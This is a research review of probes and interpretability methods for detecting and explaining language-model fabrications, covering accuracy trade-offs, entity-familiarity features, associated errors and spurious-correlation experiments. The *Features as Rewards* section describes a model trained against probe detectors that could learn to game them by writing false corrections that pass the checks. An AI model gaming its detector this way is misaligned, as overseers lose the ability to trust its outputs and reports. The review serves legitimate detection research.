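On LongFact, the LoRA probe on Llama 3.3 70B catches 72% of fabricated entities at a false positive rate of 10%. If 50 of 1,000 entities were fabricated, the probe would catch 36 and miss 14. It would also flag 95 of the 950 sound entities, so only 36 of its 131 alarms, or 27%, would be correct. In an answer with 20 entities, it would flag between two and three on average, and usually most of these would be sound.

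If 200 of the 1,000 entities were fabricated, 64% of the alarms would be correct. Labeling errors would also change the real numbers somewhat. For example, some apparent false alarms may be fabrications that Claude missed.

A mistaken highlight wastes only a little of the reader's time, but a mistaken automatic response can do more harm. Obeso and colleagues tested one such response on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token scored above 0.5 while the model was writing, the system stopped and replied that it didn't know. The results below for Llama 3.3 70B are converted from their percentages to counts per 1,000 questions.

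| | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 761 | 191 |
| Correct answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |

The probe removed 83% of wrong answers and 55% of correct ones. Accuracy on the questions the model still attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. The five models in the study lost between 46% and 71% of their correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use.

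Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The probe would cut the model's score from 21% to about 10% on the kind of benchmark that Kalai and colleagues criticise, which gives no credit for abstaining. If each wrong answer cancelled a correct one, the probe would raise the score from −337 per 1,000 questions to about zero. A model that declined every question would also score zero, so at this threshold the probe makes the model much less harmful on these questions but does not make it useful.

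### False claims about real things

Some false statements contain no invented entity. A model might name a real judge and a real case but wrongly state that the judge wrote the dissent. Labels for single names or dates are poorly suited to such errors because the error is in the relation between the names.

Obeso and colleagues' labels capture some errors of relation. Claude was told to mark a real entity as wrong if it was incorrect in its context, and it sometimes labelled a whole phrase when the error was not in any single word. One such phrase claimed that the US Senate never ratified something because a particular senator opposed it. The senator exists, but the stated role may be false. Such long spans were a minority, as half of all spans had at most about five tokens and 90% had at most about 13. The study reports no separate score for errors of relation, so it is unclear how many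 the probes catch.

Labelling whole claims deals with the problem more naturally. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini split each long answer into short, self-contained statements. A language model then processed each statement separately, and a probe used the activation at the statement's last token to estimate whether the statement was true. The training labels came from an automatic checker that searched for evidence.

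Obeso and colleagues read activations while the model was writing an entity, whereas Han and colleagues read them while a model processed a tidied-up version of the claim. Han and colleagues' method cannot flag a claim until it is complete, and it depends on GPT-4o mini splitting the text correctly. It also does not account for how claims depend on one another. If a biography gives the wrong university, for example, the professor it names there is more likely to be wrong too.

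Han and colleagues trained the probes on long answers about varied topics and tested them on biographies. The AUROC rose steadily but only slightly with the size of the Llama model.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 |

A model 135 times as large gained about three points. The probes did better than semantic entropy and about as well as the best repeated-sampling methods, with up to 100 times less computation. Checking claims by web search cost about $6.60 per 1,000 claims.

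These scores are well below the 0.87 that Obeso and colleagues reported for a linear probe, but the two studies are hard to compare. Han and colleagues tested on a different kind of text from the training data and may have trained on as few as 25 topics, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled answers. Claims that include relation errors may also be harder to classify than names and dates.

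Discarding the lowest-scoring claims generally made the remaining ones more accurate. For the 3B model, however, this worked better than discarding claims at random only after more than 70% of them had been removed. A detector with an AUROC of 0.73 can therefore be of little use at most thresholds.

### Changing what the probe reads

Some newer designs try to make the activations more informative without retraining the model. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) inserted a few vectors into the model's input, where the embeddings of ordinary tokens would go, and trained them together with the probe's weights. These vectors act somewhat like an instruction to check the answer, but they are learned directly and need not correspond to any words.

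The method did better than a linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3 32B, the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868 on trivia and from 0.737 to 0.838 on medical exam questions. The exception was the smallest model on the medical questions, where both methods performed close to chance. About five extra vectors at the beginning of the input worked best in most cases.

This method takes more computation to train than a linear probe, which can learn from stored activations, because it has to run the language model again at every training step. Training took about 85 minutes on one powerful graphics processor for Qwen3 8B on trivia and about 27 hours for Qwen3 32B on school mathematics. The method also did much worse on kinds of question missing from its training data.

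Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to find fabrications and correct them. One probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends. A second reads the activations across the whole claim and estimates whether the claim is fabricated. Both learn how much weight to give each token, so nobody has to choose a token in advance. Splitting the task in two was necessary to get a reliable detector.

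When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model, Gemma 3 12B, to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce responses that score well. Scoring with probes was about 90 times cheaper per response than having Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the retractions and corrections with web search.

A model trained against a detector may learn to score well on it without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by applying the probes to the original model's activations as it read each response. The model in training could not raise its score just by changing its own activations, but it could still learn to write false corrections that passed the probes.

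The complete system cut fabrications by 58%. It generated 32 possible responses to each flagged claim, chose the one the probes scored highest and inserted it into the text before the model continued. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model fabricating less in the first place, while 13 came from resolving the flagged claims and 35 from the effect of the inserted corrections on the rest of the answer. Using the same monitor and inserted corrections with the original model, without any reinforcement learning, cut fabrications by roughly 31%.

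## Interventions that show how a false answer is produced

A probe can detect a fabrication without showing what in the model produced it, so researchers intervene in the model's computation to find the cause. Early experiments of this kind on stored facts covered only correct answers, but later experiments on false answers build on them.

### How a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation and Apple is the attribute. They tested a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

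Only attention moves information between tokens, so the researchers blocked it selectively. They stopped the prompt's last token from attending to the subject's tokens, in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 at a time or five of GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and the drop came in earlier layers. From these and other experiments, Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has three steps:

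1. In the early layers, MLPs add information about the subject to the activation at the subject's last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads use the relation to pick out the matching attribute from the subject's activation and write it at the last token.

To test the first step, the researchers converted the activation at the subject's last token into scores for every token in the vocabulary. For Iron Man, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off several consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

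For the third step, they checked which word the attention heads' contribution at the last token favoured most. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, this word was the model's final answer in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for the MLPs' contribution. At the subject's own token, the right attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads were selecting it rather than just passing on the strongest association.

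These steps are common but not universal. In about a third of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention heads never put the answer first. The steps also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-style models but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

The route suggests that recall could fail when the early layers add little information about an unfamiliar name. The attention heads would then have little to extract, but the model would still have to produce a next word.

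### Known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 2 for known names as well as the one for unknown names. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. The two directions distinguish very similar names. The one for known names is active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and the one for unknown names is active on the invented title "20 Angry Men".

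Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between either feature's strength and the predictability of the word in ordinary web text (below 0.07 in all three models). This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the features track how predictable the words in a name are.

The features also affect the third step of recall. Two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction at a known name reduced this attention, and adding the "known" direction at an unknown name increased it. The "unknown" direction reduced attention significantly more than nine of ten random control features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, but more than only one of the ten in Gemma 2 9B.

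Steering with the "known" direction had a much weaker effect than steering with the "unknown" one. It lowered the smallest model's refusal rate only slightly and did not lower Llama's at all. It did cause fabrication in individual cases. For example, Gemma normally declined to answer a question about the invented player Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the "known" direction was added.

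Ferrando and colleagues found both features in the base model, the version Google had not yet trained to chat or to decline questions it could not answer. Chat training may therefore have connected refusals to an existing signal.

### A refusal that is on by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to describe such a connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It did not recognise the name, and it apologised that it could find no record of him. When they gave it the same name outside the chat format, in a sentence to complete, it wrote that he played pickleball. Guessing is a reasonable way to continue a text, and chat training appears to add the refusal.

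In the graph, a group of "can't answer" features drives the refusal. Features that are active in any chat activate this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers "Basketball".

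The researchers tested this account by changing the features. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it use words that suggested uncertainty.

This circuit can explain how a familiar name leads a model to fabricate an answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. With the refusal suppressed, it gave a plausible guess based on his field. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined when asked about a less famous researcher.

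The Karpathy case is a single example, and the circuit is incomplete. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The successful interventions needed strengths well above those the features had on the original prompts.

### Testing the features at natural strengths

Steering a feature very strongly can change behaviour through parts of the model that the feature does not normally affect. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) therefore tested Ferrando and colleagues' two features at strengths that occur on ordinary inputs. Che and Li used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and first reproduced the published effect. When they added the "unknown" direction from the name to the end of the prompt, the share of questions the model declined rose from 33.0% to 79.0%.

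A test on 400 new questions about unknown names changed the feature only at the name's last token. Setting the feature to a value near the top of its natural range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Setting it to the much higher value that steering produces raised refusals by 12.0 points.

Che and Li also paired 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. Gemma declined 27.7 percentage points more often when the name was unknown. If the "unknown" feature caused this difference, copying its value from each unknown name to the matching known name should reproduce most of it. Copying reproduced 12% of the difference, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. For the "known" feature, the figures were 5% and 20%. None of these four effects was clearly different from zero. The test can detect large effects. In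 Pythia-70M, copying a set of features for singular and plural subjects reproduced about 95% of the difference in which verb form the model preferred.

These results conflict with the weight edit by Ferrando and colleagues, which removed the "unknown" direction and sharply reduced refusals, possibly because the weight edit acted on every layer and token, while Che and Li changed one token in one layer. Che and Li found a similar gap with a different direction, which controls whether the model refuses instructions. Removing it in one place lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The model may therefore use the "unknown" direction elsewhere, or spread the same information over many features. The swaps do rule out that this feature, at that one token, accounts for most of the difference.

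Information about familiarity can also be easy to detect but a poor means of control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe on the same Gemma model separated real from invented entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards, though many of the invented names, such as the country Norlandia, were easy to recognise as fake. The difference between the two groups' average activations also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the model's activations made the model decline less often and fabricate more. This direction was almost perpendicular to the one that produced refusals, which the researchers had built from words that typically begin a refusal.

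In a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, one direction did control refusals both ways. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered the model along a familiarity direction in a single layer. Refusals rose from 24% to 100% on well-known Polish entities and fell from 73% to 0% on unknown ones. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the study's twelve models that declined questions without steering. Probes distinguished real names from invented ones in all four model families, but Qwen3-14B still answered questions about obscure Polish entities with confident fabrications. So a model's activations can encode that a name is unfamiliar without causing a refusal.

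### False answers with a strong link to the subject

Many fabrications about unfamiliar names come from a lack of information, but a model can also give a false answer because it has learned to associate the subject strongly with the wrong thing. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago often occur together in training data. By contrast, a model that says the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland has almost no information about her.

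Cheang and colleagues call the first kind of error an associated hallucination and the second an unassociated one. They asked the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 sentences about people. The missing fact was always a father, mother, spouse or date of birth, because each of these has a single answer that is easy to check.

To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked attention from later tokens to the person's name and compared the next-token probabilities before and after. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

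JS = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

where p and q are a token's probabilities before and after the block, m is the average of the two, and the sums run over all tokens. Suppose there are only two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the block changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10. If it changes them only to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.01, and if it changes nothing, the divergence is 0.

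The researchers set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They labelled a wrong answer associated if its divergence was above the threshold, meaning that it depended on the name more than a typical correct answer did, and unassociated otherwise.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral 7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

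### Why associated errors are hard to detect

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several detectors distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. For the three detectors that use the model's internals, they trained a separate probe for each kind of error, on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. The probes for associated errors could therefore learn from examples how those errors differ from correct answers. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

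| Detector | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's activation | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

All six worked well on unassociated errors. On associated errors, the answer's probability and the person's popularity did no better than guessing, and even the best probe was weak. At its standard threshold of 0.5, it caught 60% of associated errors but also flagged 32% of correct answers. The corresponding probe for unassociated errors caught 87% of them and flagged 7.5% of correct answers. Mistral showed the same pattern, with the last-token probe reaching an AUROC of 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones.

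Cheang and colleagues propose that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. The model produces an associated error in much the same way as a correct answer, so the activations are similar. They differ for an unassociated error because little information about the subject reaches the last token.

This would also explain why some detectors work before the model has written anything. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a small network on Llama 2 7B's activations at the end of a question. The network predicted whether the model's answer would be a hallucination with an average accuracy of 84% across 15 kinds of task. Such a detector cannot check the answer, so it probably relies on signs of how well the model can handle questions like that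 one. These signs were specific to the task, since a detector trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering.

Training a model to decline runs into the same difficulty as detection. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. They then repeated this with associated errors instead. The table shows how often each version declined new questions.

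| Questions that the original model answered with | Trained on unassociated errors | Trained on associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| An unassociated error | 82% | 23.5% |
| An associated error | 28% | 33% |

The version trained on unassociated errors declined 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those the original model had answered correctly, so the training gave it no useful ability to tell these errors from correct answers. Training directly on associated errors barely helped.

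### How much follows from the labels

Cheang and colleagues' argument may be circular. They used attention to the name to define associated errors, so it is unsurprising that these errors, like correct answers, depend on it. They acknowledge this and report several other comparisons.

In one experiment, the researchers corrupted the activations at the name's tokens and, separately, at the last token. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated errors but had less effect on unassociated errors. The researchers describe this as independent validation, but the test on the name's tokens is only partly independent, because information from those tokens can reach the answer only through attention, which the labelling test had blocked.

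Comparisons that involve no intervention are more convincing, because their results don't follow directly from how the researchers assigned the labels. In the middle layers, the name's activations were about 5% smaller for unassociated errors than for correct answers, but about the same size for associated errors. The researchers also measured how separate the groups of last-token activations were, using the silhouette coefficient, which is close to 1 for well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.40 for unassociated errors and correct answers, but 0.002 for associated errors and correct answers.

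The labels may still have made some detectors look worse than they are. Blocking the name can change the probabilities a lot when the model gives one answer a high probability, but it has less effect when the model spreads its probability over many possible names. The threshold may therefore have selected confident errors, which detectors based on the answer's probability would probably miss. Those errors are still real, and semantic entropy also failed on errors that Tan and colleagues selected differently, by whether the model repeated them.

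The probes' failure is harder to attribute to the labels, but it doesn't show that the activations contain no information about truth. An AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is clearly better than guessing. The best probe used the model's last layer, but Wang and colleagues found that middle layers work better for detecting hallucinations, so a probe there might do somewhat better on associated errors. The study covers only four kinds of fact about people and short completions by two fairly small models, so its results may not apply to long answers or other subjects.

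Associated errors made up 1,406 of Llama's 8,787 errors (16%) and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend on a strict threshold, the average for correct answers. Some correct answers fall below it too, and a lower threshold would have classed more errors as associated.

Associated errors make up a larger share of errors for the people users are most likely to ask about. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the most popular group, Llama answered 52% of questions correctly, 14% with an associated error and 34% with an unassociated one, so 29% of its errors were associated. In the least popular group, about 1 in 95 errors was associated.

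Removing the errors that are easy to detect would further raise the share of errors that are associated. Suppose the version of Llama trained on unassociated errors declined questions about the most popular people at the same rates as in its test. Out of 100 questions, it would avoid about 28 of the 34 unassociated errors but only 4 of the 14 associated ones, and it would lose 15 of the 52 correct answers. About 10 of the roughly 16 remaining errors would be associated.

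## Models trained on a known spurious correlation

Cheang and colleagues had to infer which of a model's errors came from a strong learned link. Researchers who write the training data can set the strength of the link and see how the errors change. In a 2025 experiment, researchers did this with invented people whose surnames predicted facts about them, much as a real surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace but doesn't prove it.

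### Surnames that predict a birthplace

The researchers invented 20,000 people with six attributes each: birthplace, date of birth, university, field of study, employer and place of work. For example, Gracie Tessa Howell was born in Camden, New Jersey, and works at UnitedHealth Group. The researchers trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on texts about 10,000 of these people, built from 50 templates per person, and then trained them to answer questions about half of this group. They kept the other 10,000 people for testing.

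A number ρ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly a surname predicts an attribute. Each surname has one assigned value for that attribute, such as a particular town. A person with that surname gets the assigned value with probability ρ and a random one otherwise.

Suppose the town assigned to Howell is Camden and there are 200 possible birthplaces. The table shows what a model would predict for a Howell who was not in its training data if it had learned these statistics exactly.

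| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Camden | 0.5% | 90% |
| Entropy of the answer | 5.3 nats | 0.85 nats |
| Chance that ten sampled answers all agree | Almost 0 | 35% |

The model has no information about this person in either case. For a Howell it has memorised, it gives the right town a probability close to 100% at both values of ρ. A detector based on confidence therefore has to distinguish 100% from 0.5% at ρ = 0, which is easy, but 100% from 90% at ρ = 0.9, where small imperfections in the model could hide the difference.

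### Detectors as the correlation rises

To test real detectors, the researchers took 2,000 people from the training data and created an unknown counterpart for each by changing the middle name. They asked the models where each person and counterpart was born. The detectors had to separate answers about people in the training data from answers about their counterparts.

Some detectors used the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the agreement among repeated answers or the model's stated confidence. Others, including linear probes on activations from the question or the answer, used the model's internals. AUROC, accuracy and the share of fabrications caught at a 5% false positive rate all fell as ρ rose. Over the same range, the models more often gave unknown people the town assigned to their surname, which links the detectors' failures to the shortcut.

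The researchers repeated the experiment with SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model already trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on web pages mixed with the invented biographies, which another model had rewritten in more natural prose. The detectors again got worse as ρ rose. In this experiment the unknown people were entirely new rather than copies with a changed middle name, so near-identical names cannot fully explain the decline.

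A shortcut can also lie in the wording of a question. In another version, the researchers tied questions about a person's profession to one fixed template. Without this correlation, perplexity (a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to the text) detected fabrications almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 1.0. Its performance fell sharply as the correlation grew stronger, and most of the other detectors also got worse.

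These tests count every answer about an unknown person as a fabrication because the model has no record of that person. But if new Howells follow the same pattern as the old ones, "Camden" is right about nine times in ten, and the model should be 90% confident in it. The detectors are therefore failing to separate recall from guessing, which is a different task from separating true answers from false ones. The difference between recall and guessing still matters to users, who cannot see that an answer about a particular person is based only on a surname.

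### Teaching the models to decline

The researchers also tried refusal fine-tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about people it has no record of. These refusals made up about 12% of the question-and-answer data in this stage.

A strong correlation made the models decline fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answer fewer questions about known people. Almost all of the lost accuracy came from unnecessary refusals, since the models gave few wrong answers about known people. This is what one would expect if the models had difficulty distinguishing known people from unknown ones, because changing how often they declined would not make them decline the right questions. Increasing the models' size from about 100 million to about a billion parameters did not solve the problem.

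Some of this difficulty may be specific to these small models. Even at ρ = 0, refusals hardly spread from one attribute to another, so a model that had learned to decline questions about unfamiliar people's birthplaces would still answer questions about their employers. Larger chat models seem to have a more general signal for unfamiliar names, such as the "unknown" direction that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2. A model with such a signal might more easily learn to decline, although Cheang and colleagues' attempt to teach this to Llama 3 8B also failed on errors strongly linked to the subject.

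### Co-occurrence in real questions

The researchers could not set ρ in models that companies had already trained, so they used SimpleQA's short factual questions and estimated the strength of each correlation from Wikipedia. Their estimate was the Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that mention both terms divided by the number that mention at least one.

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. A model answered "Association for Computing Machinery", but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

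| | "Computer scientist" | "Sarita Vikram Adve" |
|---|---|---|
| Association for Computing Machinery (wrong) | 0.0785 | 0.0006 |
| American Academy of Arts and Sciences (right) | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

The wrong answer is about eight times as strongly associated with the profession as the right one. The researchers conclude that the model fell back on a link between computer scientists and the Association for Computing Machinery. But the wrong answer is also more strongly associated with Adve's name, so the example cannot show which link caused the error.

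The researchers found many errors of this kind in SimpleQA and report that detectors also fail on real models when the correlation is strong. This evidence is weaker than the surname experiment because they measured the co-occurrence rather than controlling it. Questions with strong co-occurrence may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how famous the right answer is.

The real models included GPT-5, but outsiders cannot access its activations, so its results concern only its outputs. The controlled evidence about internal detectors comes from the models trained from scratch and SmolLM2-1.7B, whose activations the researchers probed.

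### Why a model that generalises is confident

The researchers also give a mathematical argument that the problem is hard to avoid. They analyse kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of training points, giving more weight to similar ones. Each input is a point on a sphere, labelled +1 or −1. The correlated region makes up a share ρ of the sphere. One half of it is 99% +1 and the other half 99% −1, so nearby points nearly always have the same label. In the rest of the sphere, the noisy region, each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so a learner can only memorise it. The noisy region corresponds to facts such as birthdays.

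The best prediction for a new point is its average label, which is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in the half that is mostly positive and 0 in the noisy region. A detector treats the size of the prediction, |f(x)|, as confidence and flags the answer if that confidence falls below a threshold τ. Ideally, the learner would be confident about everything in its training data but not about every new point that fits the correlation.

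Kernel ridge regression chooses the function f that minimises

(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

where N is the number of training points, yᵢ is the label of point xᵢ, and ‖f‖ is larger for functions that change abruptly. The researchers consider three situations:

1. With λ above zero and a kernel of fixed width, the function approaches the average label everywhere as the data grow. It becomes confident about new points in the correlated region and loses its confidence about memorised points in the noisy one.
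2. With a kernel so narrow that each training point affects only its immediate surroundings, and λ small enough, the function fits the training data and predicts 0 elsewhere. Detection would be easy, but the learner has not learned the correlation at all.
3. With λ at zero, the function fits every training label exactly. Under some conditions it still predicts new points well, which researchers call benign overfitting. This situation is the closest to a language model, which has to memorise facts and also generalise.

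In the third situation, a function that predicts well must be confident. Suppose its average squared distance from the best prediction is 0.0001. Its average absolute distance is then at most 0.01, so it can be off by more than 0.1 on at most 10% of points. If the correlated region covers half the sphere, confidence must be at least 0.88 on at least 80% of that region, including points outside the training data. As the data grow, the error shrinks towards zero and confidence approaches 0.98, so a detector that flags answers below a fixed confidence threshold misses these answers if the threshold is below 0.98. The same detector works in the noisy region, because confidence on new points approaches 0 while the training points keep their labels of +1 or −1.

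The proof assumes that the points are spread evenly over the sphere, that the kernel depends only on the difference between two points, and that the function to be learned is smooth enough for the kernel to represent. It also requires either that the number of dimensions grows with the data or that the kernel has a very narrow spike added to it. The theorem is relevant to language models because extremely wide neural networks behave like kernel regression during training. Real models have limited width and learn to predict tokens, so the theorem describes a simplified version of them. In a simulation with a small ordinary neural network, AUROC fell as the correlated region grew, as expected.

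The theorem covers only the size of the output, and other information may survive inside the learner. In the version with the spiked kernel, for example, the spike is so narrow that it responds only when an input almost coincides with a training point. A detector that could read this response would recognise a new input even in the correlated region, where the output hardly reveals that the input is new. The theorem also does not cover thresholds between 0.98 and 1, although using one would require an almost perfectly precise confidence score. The evidence against probes is therefore experimental and depends on the models and probes the researchers tried.

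### Confident errors in financial questions

Probes have done better on another kind of confident error. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three open models, each with eight or nine billion parameters, on questions from two existing datasets, FinQA and TAT-QA. The models were given excerpts from company filings and asked for a number, such as a change, a ratio or a share of a total. For example, if revenue rose from $200 million to $250 million, the increase is 25%, but a model that divides by the later figure gets 20%, and it may make the same mistake every time.

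Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. The probe was a logistic regression on activations two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Wang compared it with token probabilities and the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. The table gives AUROC on confident FinQA answers.

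| Model | Best single output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe's lead of 0.13 to 0.15 was statistically significant in all three models, and the probe also beat a classifier trained on all the output signals. Its advantage was largest on calculation errors, where the model had found the right figures, and on answers with the wrong sign. TAT-QA had too few confident errors to establish an advantage there.

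A probe that used only the question, before the model had written anything, achieved most of this lead, so much of the signal must concern which questions the model tends to get wrong. Surface features of the text also account for some of the signal. In a pilot on FinQA, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3 8B with random weights, which contains no knowledge of finance, and its AUROC was still 0.625. Scores of 0.70 to 0.77 are less impressive against that baseline than against 0.5. A probe trained on one collection also lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC when tested on the other, where it usually did worse than the output signals.

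The probe could still help an analyst decide what to check. If reviewers could inspect 20% of Qwen's answers on FinQA, they would find 45% of all errors by using the probe's ranking, compared with 37% by using the model's own judgement and 20% by choosing at random. Of the confident errors alone, they would find 40% with the probe and 23% with the model's own judgement.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

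A model may also give a confident wrong answer to a question it is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found such errors by first checking that a model answered a question correctly every time and then making small changes to the prompt. They excluded confident errors made because the model lacks the right answer, which include the surname errors.

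Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *HACK*, sorting errors by both knowledge and certainty. They asked each trivia question six times and counted the answer as known if all six attempts were correct, or unknown if all six were wrong. For known questions, they added an introduction to the prompt, such as a request for truthful answers. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after being instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

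The models gave wrong answers to between 3% and 14% of the known questions in this second stage. The introduction may not be the only reason, because the new prompts contained one worked example and the original ones had three. Depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty, 9% to 43% of these errors were highly certain. This share is weak evidence that the certain errors form a distinct group, because some errors will exceed any threshold that separates right and wrong answers imperfectly. Their recurrence is better evidence. On one dataset, the certain errors that Llama made under two different prompts overlapped by about 26% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors.

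Simhi and colleagues used steering to check that the models had the knowledge. They shifted the outputs of 48 attention heads in a direction pointing from wrong answers towards right ones. With the most natural prompts, this corrected 16% to 21% of the errors on known trivia questions but only 5% to 6% of those on unknown ones. Steering adds no facts, so the difference suggests that the right answer was more often available inside the model for known questions, although most errors on those questions remained.

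Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on errors in general but much worse on errors the model made with high certainty, while linear probes did only slightly worse on those. Training a probe on extra examples of high-certainty errors improved on existing methods by another 1 to 5 percentage points. The researchers induced all of these errors by changing prompts, and errors in ordinary use may have other causes.

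Such errors may become more important as models grow. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports that in 16% to 47% of hallucinations by Qwen and Llama chat models, the right answer already had a substantial probability when the model committed to a wrong one. This share rose steadily as model size increased from 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The model need not be highly certain when it makes these errors, since a substantial probability on the right answer leaves less for the wrong one.

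### Do the results conflict?

The surname experiment conflicts with Wang's results, and with those on questions that a model can answer, only if one takes it to show that probes fail on confident errors in general. In the other studies, the model had information that could reveal the error. The financial filings contained the figures needed for the right answer, and the trivia answers were stored in the model. When a model is asked about an unknown Howell, neither the prompt nor its weights contain the right answer.

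The tests also differ in what a probe needs to detect. FinQA questions vary in difficulty, so a probe can do fairly well by recognising the hard ones. In the surname experiment, every question asks for a birthplace, and the names of known and unknown people can differ by only a middle name, so a probe has to detect whether the model has a record of that exact person. Wang did not sort the financial errors by whether a spurious correlation had caused them, so the probe's success on FinQA does not show that it would catch errors caused by a shortcut.

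If ρ is 0.9, about one in ten Howells unknown to the model was born outside Camden, and nothing in the model can indicate which one. A detector that reads only the model could at best recognise that the model has no record of these people and flag all ten answers, including the nine that happen to be right.

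## Case reports from audits of deployed models

In the surname experiment, the researchers knew the correlation because they had planted it. An audit of a new commercial model more often starts with a strange answer whose cause nobody knows. Anthropic has published several such cases from its Claude models, many from versions it tested before release. Its auditors mostly used attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders.

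### Attribution graphs

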